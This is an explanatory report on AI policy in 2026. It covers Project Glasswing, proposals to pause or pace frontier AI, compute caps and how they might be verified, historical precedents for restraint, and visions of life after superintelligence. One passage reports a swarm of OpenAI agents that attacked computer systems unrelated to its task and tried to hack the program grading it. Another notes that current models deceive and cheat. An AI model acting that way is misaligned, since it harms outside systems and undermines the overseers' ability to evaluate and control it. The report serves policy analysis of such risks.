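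These objections rule out any permanent list of good technologies, but a technology can be useful to both attackers and defenders and still help one of them more. Developers can also give defenders a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was far better at hacking than its predecessors. The company gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software.

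The selected organisations had a head start of only about two months. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Criminals who want a model without safeguards may need one that they can download and alter. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which would have given criminals something comparable to Mythos Preview by about November. Half a year is plenty of time to repair a web browser that updates itself overnight, but it is much less useful to a hospital that runs the same software for a decade.

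It is also unclear how much the model favoured defence. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Defenders mainly need to find and repair flaws. A working attack helps them decide which repairs are urgent, but it helps attackers more. Tests of the model's abilities also can't measure how many break-ins the programme prevented.

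Glasswing changed who got a dangerous ability first, but Anthropic had already built that ability. The programme also fails Buterin's test, because a single company chose which defenders to help. Still, Anthropic held back a product it could have sold, so competition doesn't determine every release date.

### Will people build everything anyway?

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course, whatever people choose. Bostrom's careful version, the technology completion conjecture, holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could provide. If so, holding back a dangerous technology may look pointless.

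But the conjecture contains no dates, and the risk in the virus example depends entirely on when the technologies arrive, which can vary enormously. Charles Babbage planned a mechanical calculating machine in the 1820s, and Sandberg thinks the engineers of the time could probably have made it, but most of it wasn't built until 1991.

A dangerous technology becomes harder to delay as more people become able to build it. If 20 laboratories each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous experiment is worth doing, there is a 64% chance that at least one goes ahead. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas call this the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg points out that the same arithmetic favours protective technology, since a good vaccine project that each of 20 funders has only a 5% chance of backing has a 64% chance of being funded. New funding also meets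 less political resistance than a ban.

The argument for concentrating on protection is a good one, but it applies to inventing defences, not to installing them. No single funder can put filters in every building, even though a single laboratory can release a virus. An intelligence explosion would greatly widen the gap between how fast defences are invented and how fast they are installed. If AI could design a virus and its vaccine in the same week, it would hardly matter which came first, because people would have to rely on the filters, stockpiles and secure software they already had. Work on defences that take years to install therefore has to start well before AI can design the attack.

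Some recipes for ruin may have no defence. Nielsen's extreme example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth, which he thinks is logically possible but implausible. He is more worried about tiny machines that copy themselves. If a threat has no defence, there is no protective technology to develop first, and people can only try to prevent or delay the dangerous one.

### Finding out too late

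Any plan that requires people to sort dangerous technologies from protective ones in advance also faces the Collingridge dilemma, which the social scientist David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

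Even a substitute chosen for its safety can turn out to be dangerous. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs. Decades later, scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. Experts can also miss military uses they are looking for. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to keep surfaces from reflecting radar. Soviet censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used it to design a stealth bomber.

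Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly to align AI. But it also helped turn language models into popular chatbots, whose success drew a lot of money into building more powerful AI.

Sandberg replies that some dangers are predictable. Before anyone had built a nuclear bomb, physicists knew it would be far more destructive than a chemical one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Steady progress also gives some warning, as when better language models made better scams likely. People can sometimes change course late if an alternative is ready. When governments agreed to phase out CFCs, the largest manufacturer, DuPont, had been looking for replacements for more than a decade, and it supported the change.

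The safest technologies to speed up are those that would be useful even if forecasts turn out to be wrong. Clean indoor air protects people from airborne viruses whether they come from a laboratory or an animal, and secure software keeps out both human thieves and rogue AI. Alignment research is riskier because methods developed on today's models may not work on very different future ones, but it is also the protection people will need most if superintelligence arrives within a few years.

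## Could development be slowed in practice?

Filters, vaccines and secure software take years to put in place, and superhuman AI may arrive sooner. People who worry about this have proposed three ways to slow AI down. A pause temporarily stops frontier development, meaning work on the most capable models. Pacing only slows it. A ban stops it until the world meets some condition. No government has adopted any of these. Since the summer of 2026, however, the heads of leading AI companies have called for pacing, and one company has begun delaying its own work.

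### Who would have to stop what

The best-known proposal came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. In an open letter in March 2023, it asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company that July, but no laboratory stopped.

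In October 2025 the institute organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The statement is short enough that people with very different politics could sign it, but it leaves open who would enforce the ban and who would decide when scientists agree.

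Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, had already suggested numerical limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would cap the computing power used to train a model and the rate at which anyone may run it. Yudkowsky and Soares want a far lower limit. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that nobody should have more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, though they admit that nobody knows what limit would be safe. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the newest proposal.

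| Proposal | Who must stop | What they must stop | For how long | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter (March 2023) | All AI laboratories | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | No named body; governments step in if laboratories refuse |
| Aguirre (March 2025) | Everyone, starting with the US and China | Training with more than 10^27 operations, or running a model at more than 10^20 a second | No end date | Governments, then an international body, with controls built into chips |
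| Yudkowsky and Soares (September 2025) | Everyone | Holding more than eight top chips unmonitored; publishing research on more powerful AI techniques | No end date | An international authority, with military force as a last resort |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) | Everyone | Developing superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | No named body |
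| Amodei (September 2026) | Frontier companies, first in democracies and then worldwide | Advancing faster than safety work can follow, with no numerical limit | No end date; he hopes to gain a year or two | Outside evaluators working inside each company |

The proposed limits on computing power differ widely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4. Aguirre's cap is about fifty times higher, and training runs that grew fourfold a year from GPT-4's size would reach it in about three years. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty with a cap of 10^24, about a twentieth of GPT-4's total. It would also require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a standard AI chip made by Nvidia. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so someone with 16 of them would need about five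 years to reach the treaty's cap. The registration threshold is set low to make secret training runs impractically slow.

### How the companies came round to pacing

Earlier in 2026, Amodei considered even a substantial slowdown untenable because he thought authoritarian countries would keep going. By June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI. OpenAI argued that no single laboratory should decide the pace and that democratic governments should set the rules. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the American government for tools to slow AI if necessary, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the wording of the request.

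On September 12, Amodei published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading it. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

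He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers now have something useful to study. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later depends on the same idea.

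Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees, so they could check its safety commitments and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, without waiting for anyone else.

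Altman replied in a post, reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and would admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was reportedly supportive but more cautious. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that two days after the essay appeared, President Trump called its premise a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

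On September 29, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. Amodei called it "a start". The accord adopts part of his first step but does not limit the pace of development.

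By the end of November, Anthropic had slowed down a little on its own. It put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved staff to security and monitoring. Those staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The repairs don't show how much safer the next model will be, but they are an answer to Amodei's own question about what anyone would do with the extra time.

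Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. A waiting period sets a minimum length for each round of self-improvement, so the rounds can't keep getting shorter. If each new model were twice as capable as the last, a 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 doublings a year, while a 90-day wait would allow about four. A 14-day wait would prevent an overnight intelligence explosion but still allow a very fast one.

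*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later, Amodei said he would support one if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, Betz, 2026). The two statements are compatible if his main objection is that authoritarian states might get ahead. But he also objected that a pause would delay AI's benefits, and a global freeze would delay them even more.

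### Who would set the pace?

Amodei says that coordinated pacing would let American companies do safety work without losing their commercial advantage. That makes the plan easier for them to accept, but it also makes outsiders suspicious, since a limit on everyone's progress tends to protect whoever is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. In a newsletter version, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also criticizes Amodei's comparison of evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, because the threat of serious government penalties backs bank supervisors but not evaluators such as METR.

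The events of October support this objection. METR's reviewers found Anthropic's risk report inadequate for ruling out misalignment, but they could not make the company hold back a model. Evaluators can still help maintain an agreement once one exists, by telling the public or a rival when a company is breaking a promise.

Competition law is another difficulty, because a pact between rivals to develop products more slowly looks much like a cartel. Some companies want an exemption from antitrust law, a request that Hanley and Rao (2026) call a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Governments could avoid the problem by setting the pace themselves, because companies that obey the same law aren't colluding.

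Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who popularised the term AGI, also criticises pacing. He has spent years trying to build AGI in open, decentralised networks. Anyone with that aim has reason to dislike an agreement between a few large companies, because it could keep those companies in charge of the technology for longer. But if open projects were exempt, a company could avoid the limits by moving its research into one of them.

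### When does each side prefer to race?

Companies and countries both hesitate to slow down alone, but whether they should race depends on how dangerous they think racing is. Suppose two countries can each race or hold back. A country scores 100 if it survives level with its rival, 130 if it survives in the lead, 50 if it survives behind, and nothing if there is a catastrophe. If both hold back, the chance of catastrophe is 5%, so each can expect 95. The other expected scores depend on how much racing adds to the danger:

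| Chance of catastrophe | If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% if one races, 30% if both do | Hold back 95, race 104 | Hold back 40, race 70 | Race in either case |
| 40% if one races, 60% if both do | Hold back 95, race 78 | Hold back 30, race 40 | Do what the rival does |
| 60% if one races, 85% if both do | Hold back 95, race 52 | Hold back 20, race 15 | Hold back in either case |

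At the lowest level of danger, both countries race and score 70, although both would have scored 95 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies' position the same way. Promises don't help here because each side gains by breaking them, and only a penalty for racing would change the result.

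At the middle level, each country wants to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Let *p* be the chance that the rival really holds back. Holding back is then better when

95*p* + 30(1 − *p*) > 78*p* + 40(1 − *p*)

which is true when *p* is above about 37%. Inspections could provide that much confidence, so in this case a treaty could work even with weak penalties. At the highest level, a country should stop even if its rival won't, because joining the race would cut everyone's chance of survival from 40% to 15%.

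Each government acts on its own estimate of the danger. If Washington believes the middle row and Beijing believes the top one, China will race, so the United States will too. In September, China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as "fearmongering". *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) argues that this partly reflects China's fierce opposition to American attempts to contain its economy, and that Beijing may change its mind as Chinese companies find dangerous behaviour in their own models. Sharing evidence about accidents could therefore help secure an agreement as much as diplomacy could.

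The value of the lead matters too. If it were 110 instead of 130, racing alone at the lowest level of danger would score only 88, and both countries would prefer to hold back together. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model doesn't automatically bring military domination, which also depends on factories, energy and allies. This criticism is fair for a lead of a few months, but weaker if an intelligence explosion could turn those months into an enormous advantage.

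Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. The controls make an American slowdown less risky by keeping China further behind, but they also give Beijing a reason to see any proposal to slow down as another attempt to contain it. It is uncertain how far China could catch up during an American pause. American officials accuse Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones. If the officials are right, an American pause would slow China too.

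A government can punish companies in its own country for racing, but rival countries have no such authority above them. Without that enforcement, a developer that holds back can lose significant ground. Amodei wrote that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Leicht warns that if even one major developer refuses to join a slowdown, the danger remains almost as great.

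### Could anyone check?

Large training runs are hard to hide. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Reaching Aguirre's cap of 10^27 operations would take 100,000 H100s about 290 days, and a data centre of that size uses as much electricity as a small city. Such buildings are visible in satellite images, and inspectors can count the chips.

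Small training runs are much easier to hide than large ones, and better algorithms make them more powerful. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after five years a developer could do as much with 10^24 operations as with 2.4 × 10^26 at the start. A fixed cap on computation would gradually stop working, so a treaty that limits only hardware would delay development by years rather than decades. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares also want to restrict research, although research is harder to inspect than chips.

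Pacing is harder to check than a ban, which any large training run would violate. Under a pacing agreement, large data centres can run legally, so inspectors have to work out what the companies are using them for. Leicht and Singer say that companies haven't yet agreed on what to measure, and that the science of verification is "nascent". To enforce Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, an evaluator would have to confirm that no researcher had used the new model to improve its successor.

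The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with a simpler option, a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce the pause by making companies use all their computing power to run existing models. Inspectors would still have to tell ordinary use from disguised research, but they wouldn't have to judge what pace of improvement is too fast.

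### When scientists and governments held back

In July 1974, a group of leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists complied for about seven months and used the time to write safety rules. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with these rules, which were stricter for more dangerous experiments.

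AI companies would find this harder to copy. The biologists belonged to a small field that depended on public money, so the American government could enforce the rules by refusing grants. The biotechnology industry barely existed yet, so nobody gave up a trillion-dollar market by waiting. The experiments also turned out to be safer than people had feared, so the rules loosened over time. If AI turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the rules would have to get stricter as the profits grow.

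Restraint has lasted longer over edits to human embryos that future generations would inherit. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to create children this way until the method was safe and there was "broad societal consensus", conditions very similar to those in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Nobody has publicly confirmed another such birth since his experiments.

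The norm survived a violation, which is encouraging, but one small team was enough to break it. That violation harmed a few children at most, whereas a single violation of a ban on superintelligence might kill everyone. Embryo editing also offers little to most people, because parents who want to avoid passing on a disease can usually screen embryos instead. Even so, an American start-up announced in 2025 that it had raised $30 million for research on embryo editing.

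The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 failed to stop the Soviet Union, which signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. The treaty had no inspections, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The case is a strong argument against signing an AI treaty without inspections, even though a large data centre is easier to find than a germ laboratory, which can look just like a vaccine factory.

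Toby Ord argued in July 2026 that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty to enforce it are both possible. History supports that claim better than it supports Vinge's view that a ban only ensures someone else builds superintelligence first. People have held back from technologies they knew how to build, sometimes for decades. But none of those technologies had the support of such rich companies, or offered its owners so much military and economic power.

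### How a pause could backfire

In Gan's model, a pause can be followed by a rush, which would be larger after a longer pause. If the supply of AI computing power quadruples each year, as Gan assumes, it reaches 16 times its starting level after a two-year pause, and researchers may have improved their algorithms too. Improvements that would have come in steps, with time to notice problems at each one, could then come in a single jump.

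The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. A limit on training alone would let chips pile up, because companies could still earn money by running existing models and use it to buy more chips. Yudkowsky and Soares's limit on chips would prevent this buildup. If chips did pile up, governments could phase in their use for training by raising the limit in stages. Doubling the limit every year, for example, would spread a 16-fold increase over four years.

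There is little evidence that progress jumps after a pause. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for such jumps in the history of other technologies and found no good examples. OpenAI's recent progress may be a small one, if gw is right that its models improved suddenly because the company was catching up on delayed pretraining. The mechanism is plausible enough that any plan for a pause should also cover how to end it.

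Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, several of which concern timing. A pause that comes too early may achieve nothing and make people unwilling to try again, while a dangerous system may already be running if the pause comes too late. The failure of the 2023 letter didn't put people off, since far more powerful people were asking for a slowdown three years later. But nobody paused in 2023, so we don't know how people would react to a costly pause that seemed pointless afterwards.

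The best-supported worry is that careful developers would stop while careless ones continued. The Soviet weapons programme is a clear example of cheating by a state, and He Jiankui's work is an example of cheating by an individual. Similar cheating in AI would shift development towards people who hide their work and would probably get less help with safety. This is a reason to insist on inspections and to avoid a long pause by one country alone.

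Bostrom also worries that a pause might never end, or that the powers needed to enforce it might support a tyranny. The history of nuclear power gives some support to the first fear, but temporary pauses in biology have usually ended. The moratorium before Asilomar lasted months, and an American pause in funding for experiments that make certain viruses more dangerous lasted from 2014 to 2017. There is no real precedent for a tyranny growing out of a technology treaty. International inspectors have monitored nuclear material since the 1950s without gaining the power to govern. But a limit of eight chips would affect many more offices and universities than nuclear inspections do, and would become more intrusive as ordinary computers improved.

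### Law and politics in late 2026

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law. According to Transformer, a publication on AI policy, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that they may get a chilly response from the White House. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after passage, so even if it passed in January,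 those provisions would come too late for the superhuman AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027. For now, US companies give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release under a voluntary framework, though it isn't entirely voluntary in practice. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and an analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws on unfair business practices, asking a court to block further development of the most advanced models. China rejected pacing in September, but its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation in November, and an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned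 that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The US and Chinese governments have also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is far less than a treaty but lets them share evidence of danger.

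## What good futures have been described?

People who want AI sooner and people who want a pause both have some later world in mind, but few describe it. The philosopher William MacAskill writes in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* that "almost no one has articulated a positive vision for what comes after superintelligence". Still, at least six people have described part of one. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have written about the benefits they expect. Nick Bostrom has written a book about life after technology has solved every practical problem, and Eric Drexler argues that abundance could make fighting over resources pointless. Anthony Aguirre wants powerful tools without superintelligence, while the writer Ramez Naam wants many competing AIs instead of a single dominant one.

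Five questions apply to each of these futures: who holds power, how people share the wealth, what they do with their lives, how they treat digital minds (AI systems or copies of human minds that might have feelings), and which decisions they could still reverse.

### A century of medicine in a decade

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) gives the most detailed account of the benefits. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He doesn't expect them to transform the world immediately, because extra intelligence helps only until progress is limited by something else, such as how fast cells grow.

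Even so, Amodei thinks biology would gain a lot. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. One example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system now used to edit genes. Scientists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it this way, so cleverer researchers might have got there much sooner. If AI made such discoveries ten times as often, he reasons, biology and medicine could advance by 50 to 100 years in 5 to 10. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Within the decade, he expects doctors to prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, cure most mental illness, perhaps cut cancer deaths by 95%, and double the human lifespan to about 150.

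The longer lifespan would be hard to confirm. Nobody can show within ten years that people will live to 150, so researchers would have to rely on biological signs of ageing. But a drug can improve those signs without lengthening anyone's life. Amodei acknowledges the problem and thinks reliable signs might be the most important thing to find.

He is less confident about poverty. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in the developing world, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa, with about $2,000 of GDP per person, to China's current level in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so only the ten-year figure comes close to China's level, and population growth would lower it further. He also says that much of the rest of the developing world would overtake today's United States, at about $75,000. A country would have to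 start at about $12,000 to do that in ten years, and India is at about $3,000.

Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, expects similar abundance. He thinks that the takeoff has already started, that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that the cost of intelligence will fall towards the cost of the electricity needed to run it. In his account, the singularity happens gradually, and people go on loving their families and swimming in lakes.

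Aguirre thinks people could have most of this without superintelligence. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the danger comes from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and capability in one system. He would allow Tool AI, which stops short of that combination. A program that plays Go better than any human is a safe example because it can do nothing else. Aguirre admits that cures would take longer this way, which he calls "a real cost". He thinks people could probably manage such tools, as long as the tools stay about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. Developers have since gone well past that level, so reaching his world might now mean giving up systems that people already use.

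These visions largely agree about health and material plenty, and differ mainly on how quickly they would arrive. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 forum post, calls this agreement the "cure cancer, solve energy" consensus and objects that it leaves out the hard questions, such as who governs afterwards.

### Who would be in charge?

Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will help democracy the way it helps medicine, since dictators can use it too. He wants a coalition of democracies to take the lead by developing AI quickly and keeping advanced chips from its rivals. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits with countries that support it, until even its opponents would be better off joining. He hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy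 seemed to have won.

In his January 2026 companion essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also warned about what the winners might do. Dictators today depend on soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders. An army of AI-controlled drones might not refuse, whether it belonged to a dictator or an elected president. He would forbid democracies to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home, and he wants enough people to share control of automated weapons that a handful couldn't seize power. He also lists AI companies as a possible threat, which he admits is awkward because he runs one.

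Amodei's coalition would have to be strong enough to overpower any rival, so nobody outside it could make it keep its promises. He would restrain it with new laws, oversight from outside the executive and an international taboo, but he also notes that safeguards in some democracies are already eroding.

Altman would spread power more widely. Once researchers have solved alignment, he wants superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Users would have a lot of freedom within broad limits set by society. He doesn't say how billions of people would agree on those limits, or what should happen if companies start selling superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz objects that Altman is trying to convince readers everything will be fine, when by default it won't be.

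In the essay *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam (2026) contrasts two possible worlds, which he calls Singleton and Plural. In the Singleton world, the most trustworthy people happen to build superintelligence first, and everyone's safety depends on how well they designed it. In the Plural world, almost everyone has access to powerful AI, and many systems keep one another in check. Naam prefers the Plural world. He argues that concentrated power caused some of the last century's greatest catastrophes, while the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments, so anyone who wants a Singleton bears the burden of proof.

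History is good evidence against trusting any single ruler, but it is weaker evidence that spreading AI widely would be safe. Societies recovered from the harm that printing and the internet did, and they might not recover from an engineered pandemic. One reader made this point by asking people to picture "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". The fear of losing control also no longer rests only on thought experiments, since OpenAI's swarm of agents carried out an attack. And a plural world might not stay plural because, as Amodei points out, self-improving AI could let whoever is ahead keep extending their lead.

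Aguirre would spread power through publicly owned AI and through assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first. He would restrict which models developers may release for download, because users can remove the safeguards. He also doubts that open models would do much to break up concentrated power, since Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives.

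### Sharing a much larger total

Drexler (2018) offers a reason why even selfish countries might choose to share. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk he reworked as a 2024 article, he asked what would happen if humanity had a thousand times as many resources. He calls the good outcome Paretopia, after "Pareto improvement", the economist's term for a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off.

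Suppose two countries each own half of the world's resources, and each values every doubling of its wealth equally. AI then increases the total. The countries can split the new total equally, or one can try to grab 90% of it. If the grab fails, the conflict leaves both countries with only what they have today.

| Total resources | Equal split | Successful grab | Chance of success that would justify a grab |
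|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times today's | 1.5 times as rich (0.58 doublings) | 2.7 times as rich (1.43 doublings) | Above 41% |
| 1,000 times today's | 1,000 times as rich (9.97 doublings) | 1,800 times as rich (10.81 doublings) | Above 92% |

With modest growth, it can be worth a country trying to seize more than an equal share even when it will probably fail. With thousandfold growth, an equal split gives each country most of the benefit it could get by winning, so it should fight only if it is almost certain to succeed. If the value of extra wealth falls off faster, as in Jones's cautious case with a risk aversion of 2, even a 1 in 2,000 chance of destroying the new wealth would be too high.

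In this model, abundance discourages fighting because there is more to lose, so the argument depends on the conflict threatening the new wealth. If the loser of a fight instead ended up with 10% and the winner with 90%, a grab would be worth trying whenever its chance of success was above 73%, however large the total. Drexler adds in a note that most people would care much less about doubling an enormous windfall than about doubling what they have now. The formula leaves this out, and including it would strengthen his case.

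Countries also fight over things that abundance can't multiply, such as status or a holy site. Drexler thinks great wealth would somewhat ease competition for status, but concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem. Countries would also have to believe in the abundance before it arrived. *Mapping Positive Visions* warns of a "last scramble" for position just beforehand, when a small lead might decide who gets what.

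Even if countries share, their citizens might not benefit. Amodei points out that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP, equivalent to $600 billion today, and that Elon Musk already had about $700 billion at the start of 2026. He argues that democracy depends on the economy needing its citizens, who could lose their influence along with their jobs. He proposes progressive taxes and more giving by the rich, but only to buy time. For the long run, he suggested in his 2024 essay that a universal basic income would be a small part of the answer, and raised the idea of an economy run by AI systems that hand out resources to humans.

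Aguirre would give everyone a basic income or a basic stock of assets, make AI companies pay the people whose data trained their models, and invest some of the taxes on those companies in a public fund that pays dividends. He also hopes to preserve wages. In the economic models he cites, pay rises while AI takes over parts of people's jobs and collapses once it can do nearly everything, so stopping short of AGI would prevent the collapse. But most countries have no large AI company to tax. Aguirre mentions a fund that all of humanity would own, but doesn't explain how to persuade countries with such companies to pay into it.

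Altman relies on cheap access to AI and expects the world to get rich so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before, but he doesn't choose one. Even with an excellent AI assistant, people without an income would still need money for rent.

### Life without being needed

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) assumes that people have built superintelligence safely, governed it well and used the resulting wealth well, then asks what would be left for them to do.

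In a review, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the jobs, from deep redundancy. Bostrom thinks people could cope with shallow redundancy by developing a culture of leisure that taught them to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. Amodei is similarly relaxed. He enjoys trying to cycle up a mountain faster and doesn't mind that someone somewhere is much better at it. Altman expects new jobs that would feel important to the people doing them but look fake to us, as many of our jobs would to a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago.

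Deep redundancy also removes the practical reasons for leisure. Cycling up a mountain makes Amodei fitter, but in Bostrom's world tiny machines could condition his body while he slept. People would not need to study either, because AI could edit new knowledge directly into their brains.

Bostrom's answers include what he calls artificial purpose, in which people take on challenges that AI has designed for them. This can work the way games do, since a runner who took a car to the finish line wouldn't have won the race. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* mentions another of his suggestions, the "gift of purpose", which comes from a friend who needs you personally to do something. For example, if your daughter wants you to sing at her wedding, a better singer can't take your place.

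A harder objection comes from the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must produce something of value, which people couldn't do if their efforts made no difference. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough, and that utopia would offer more opportunities for it. He also thinks intense pleasure and beauty might make up for any lack of meaning. Hammerton complains that Bostrom never explains how to weigh them against meaning, so readers can't tell whether the exchange would be worth it.

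Metz's condition may be easier to meet than it looks, because the parent who sings at the wedding produces something that no machine could. But this holds only while people care who does things for them. Altman thinks humans are "hard-wired" to care about one another, whereas Bostrom assumes that human nature would become fully malleable. People who could edit their own desires might stop caring.

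Calum Chace, who writes about AI, doubts that a solved world is possible, because every solution so far has revealed new problems. Amodei worries about people who let an AI watch everything they do and tell them what to do next. They might live well by most measures, but without freedom or any pride in what they had achieved. Companies could sell that kind of assistant long before anyone built a solved world, so the question of purpose could arise well before then.

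### Digital minds and lasting decisions

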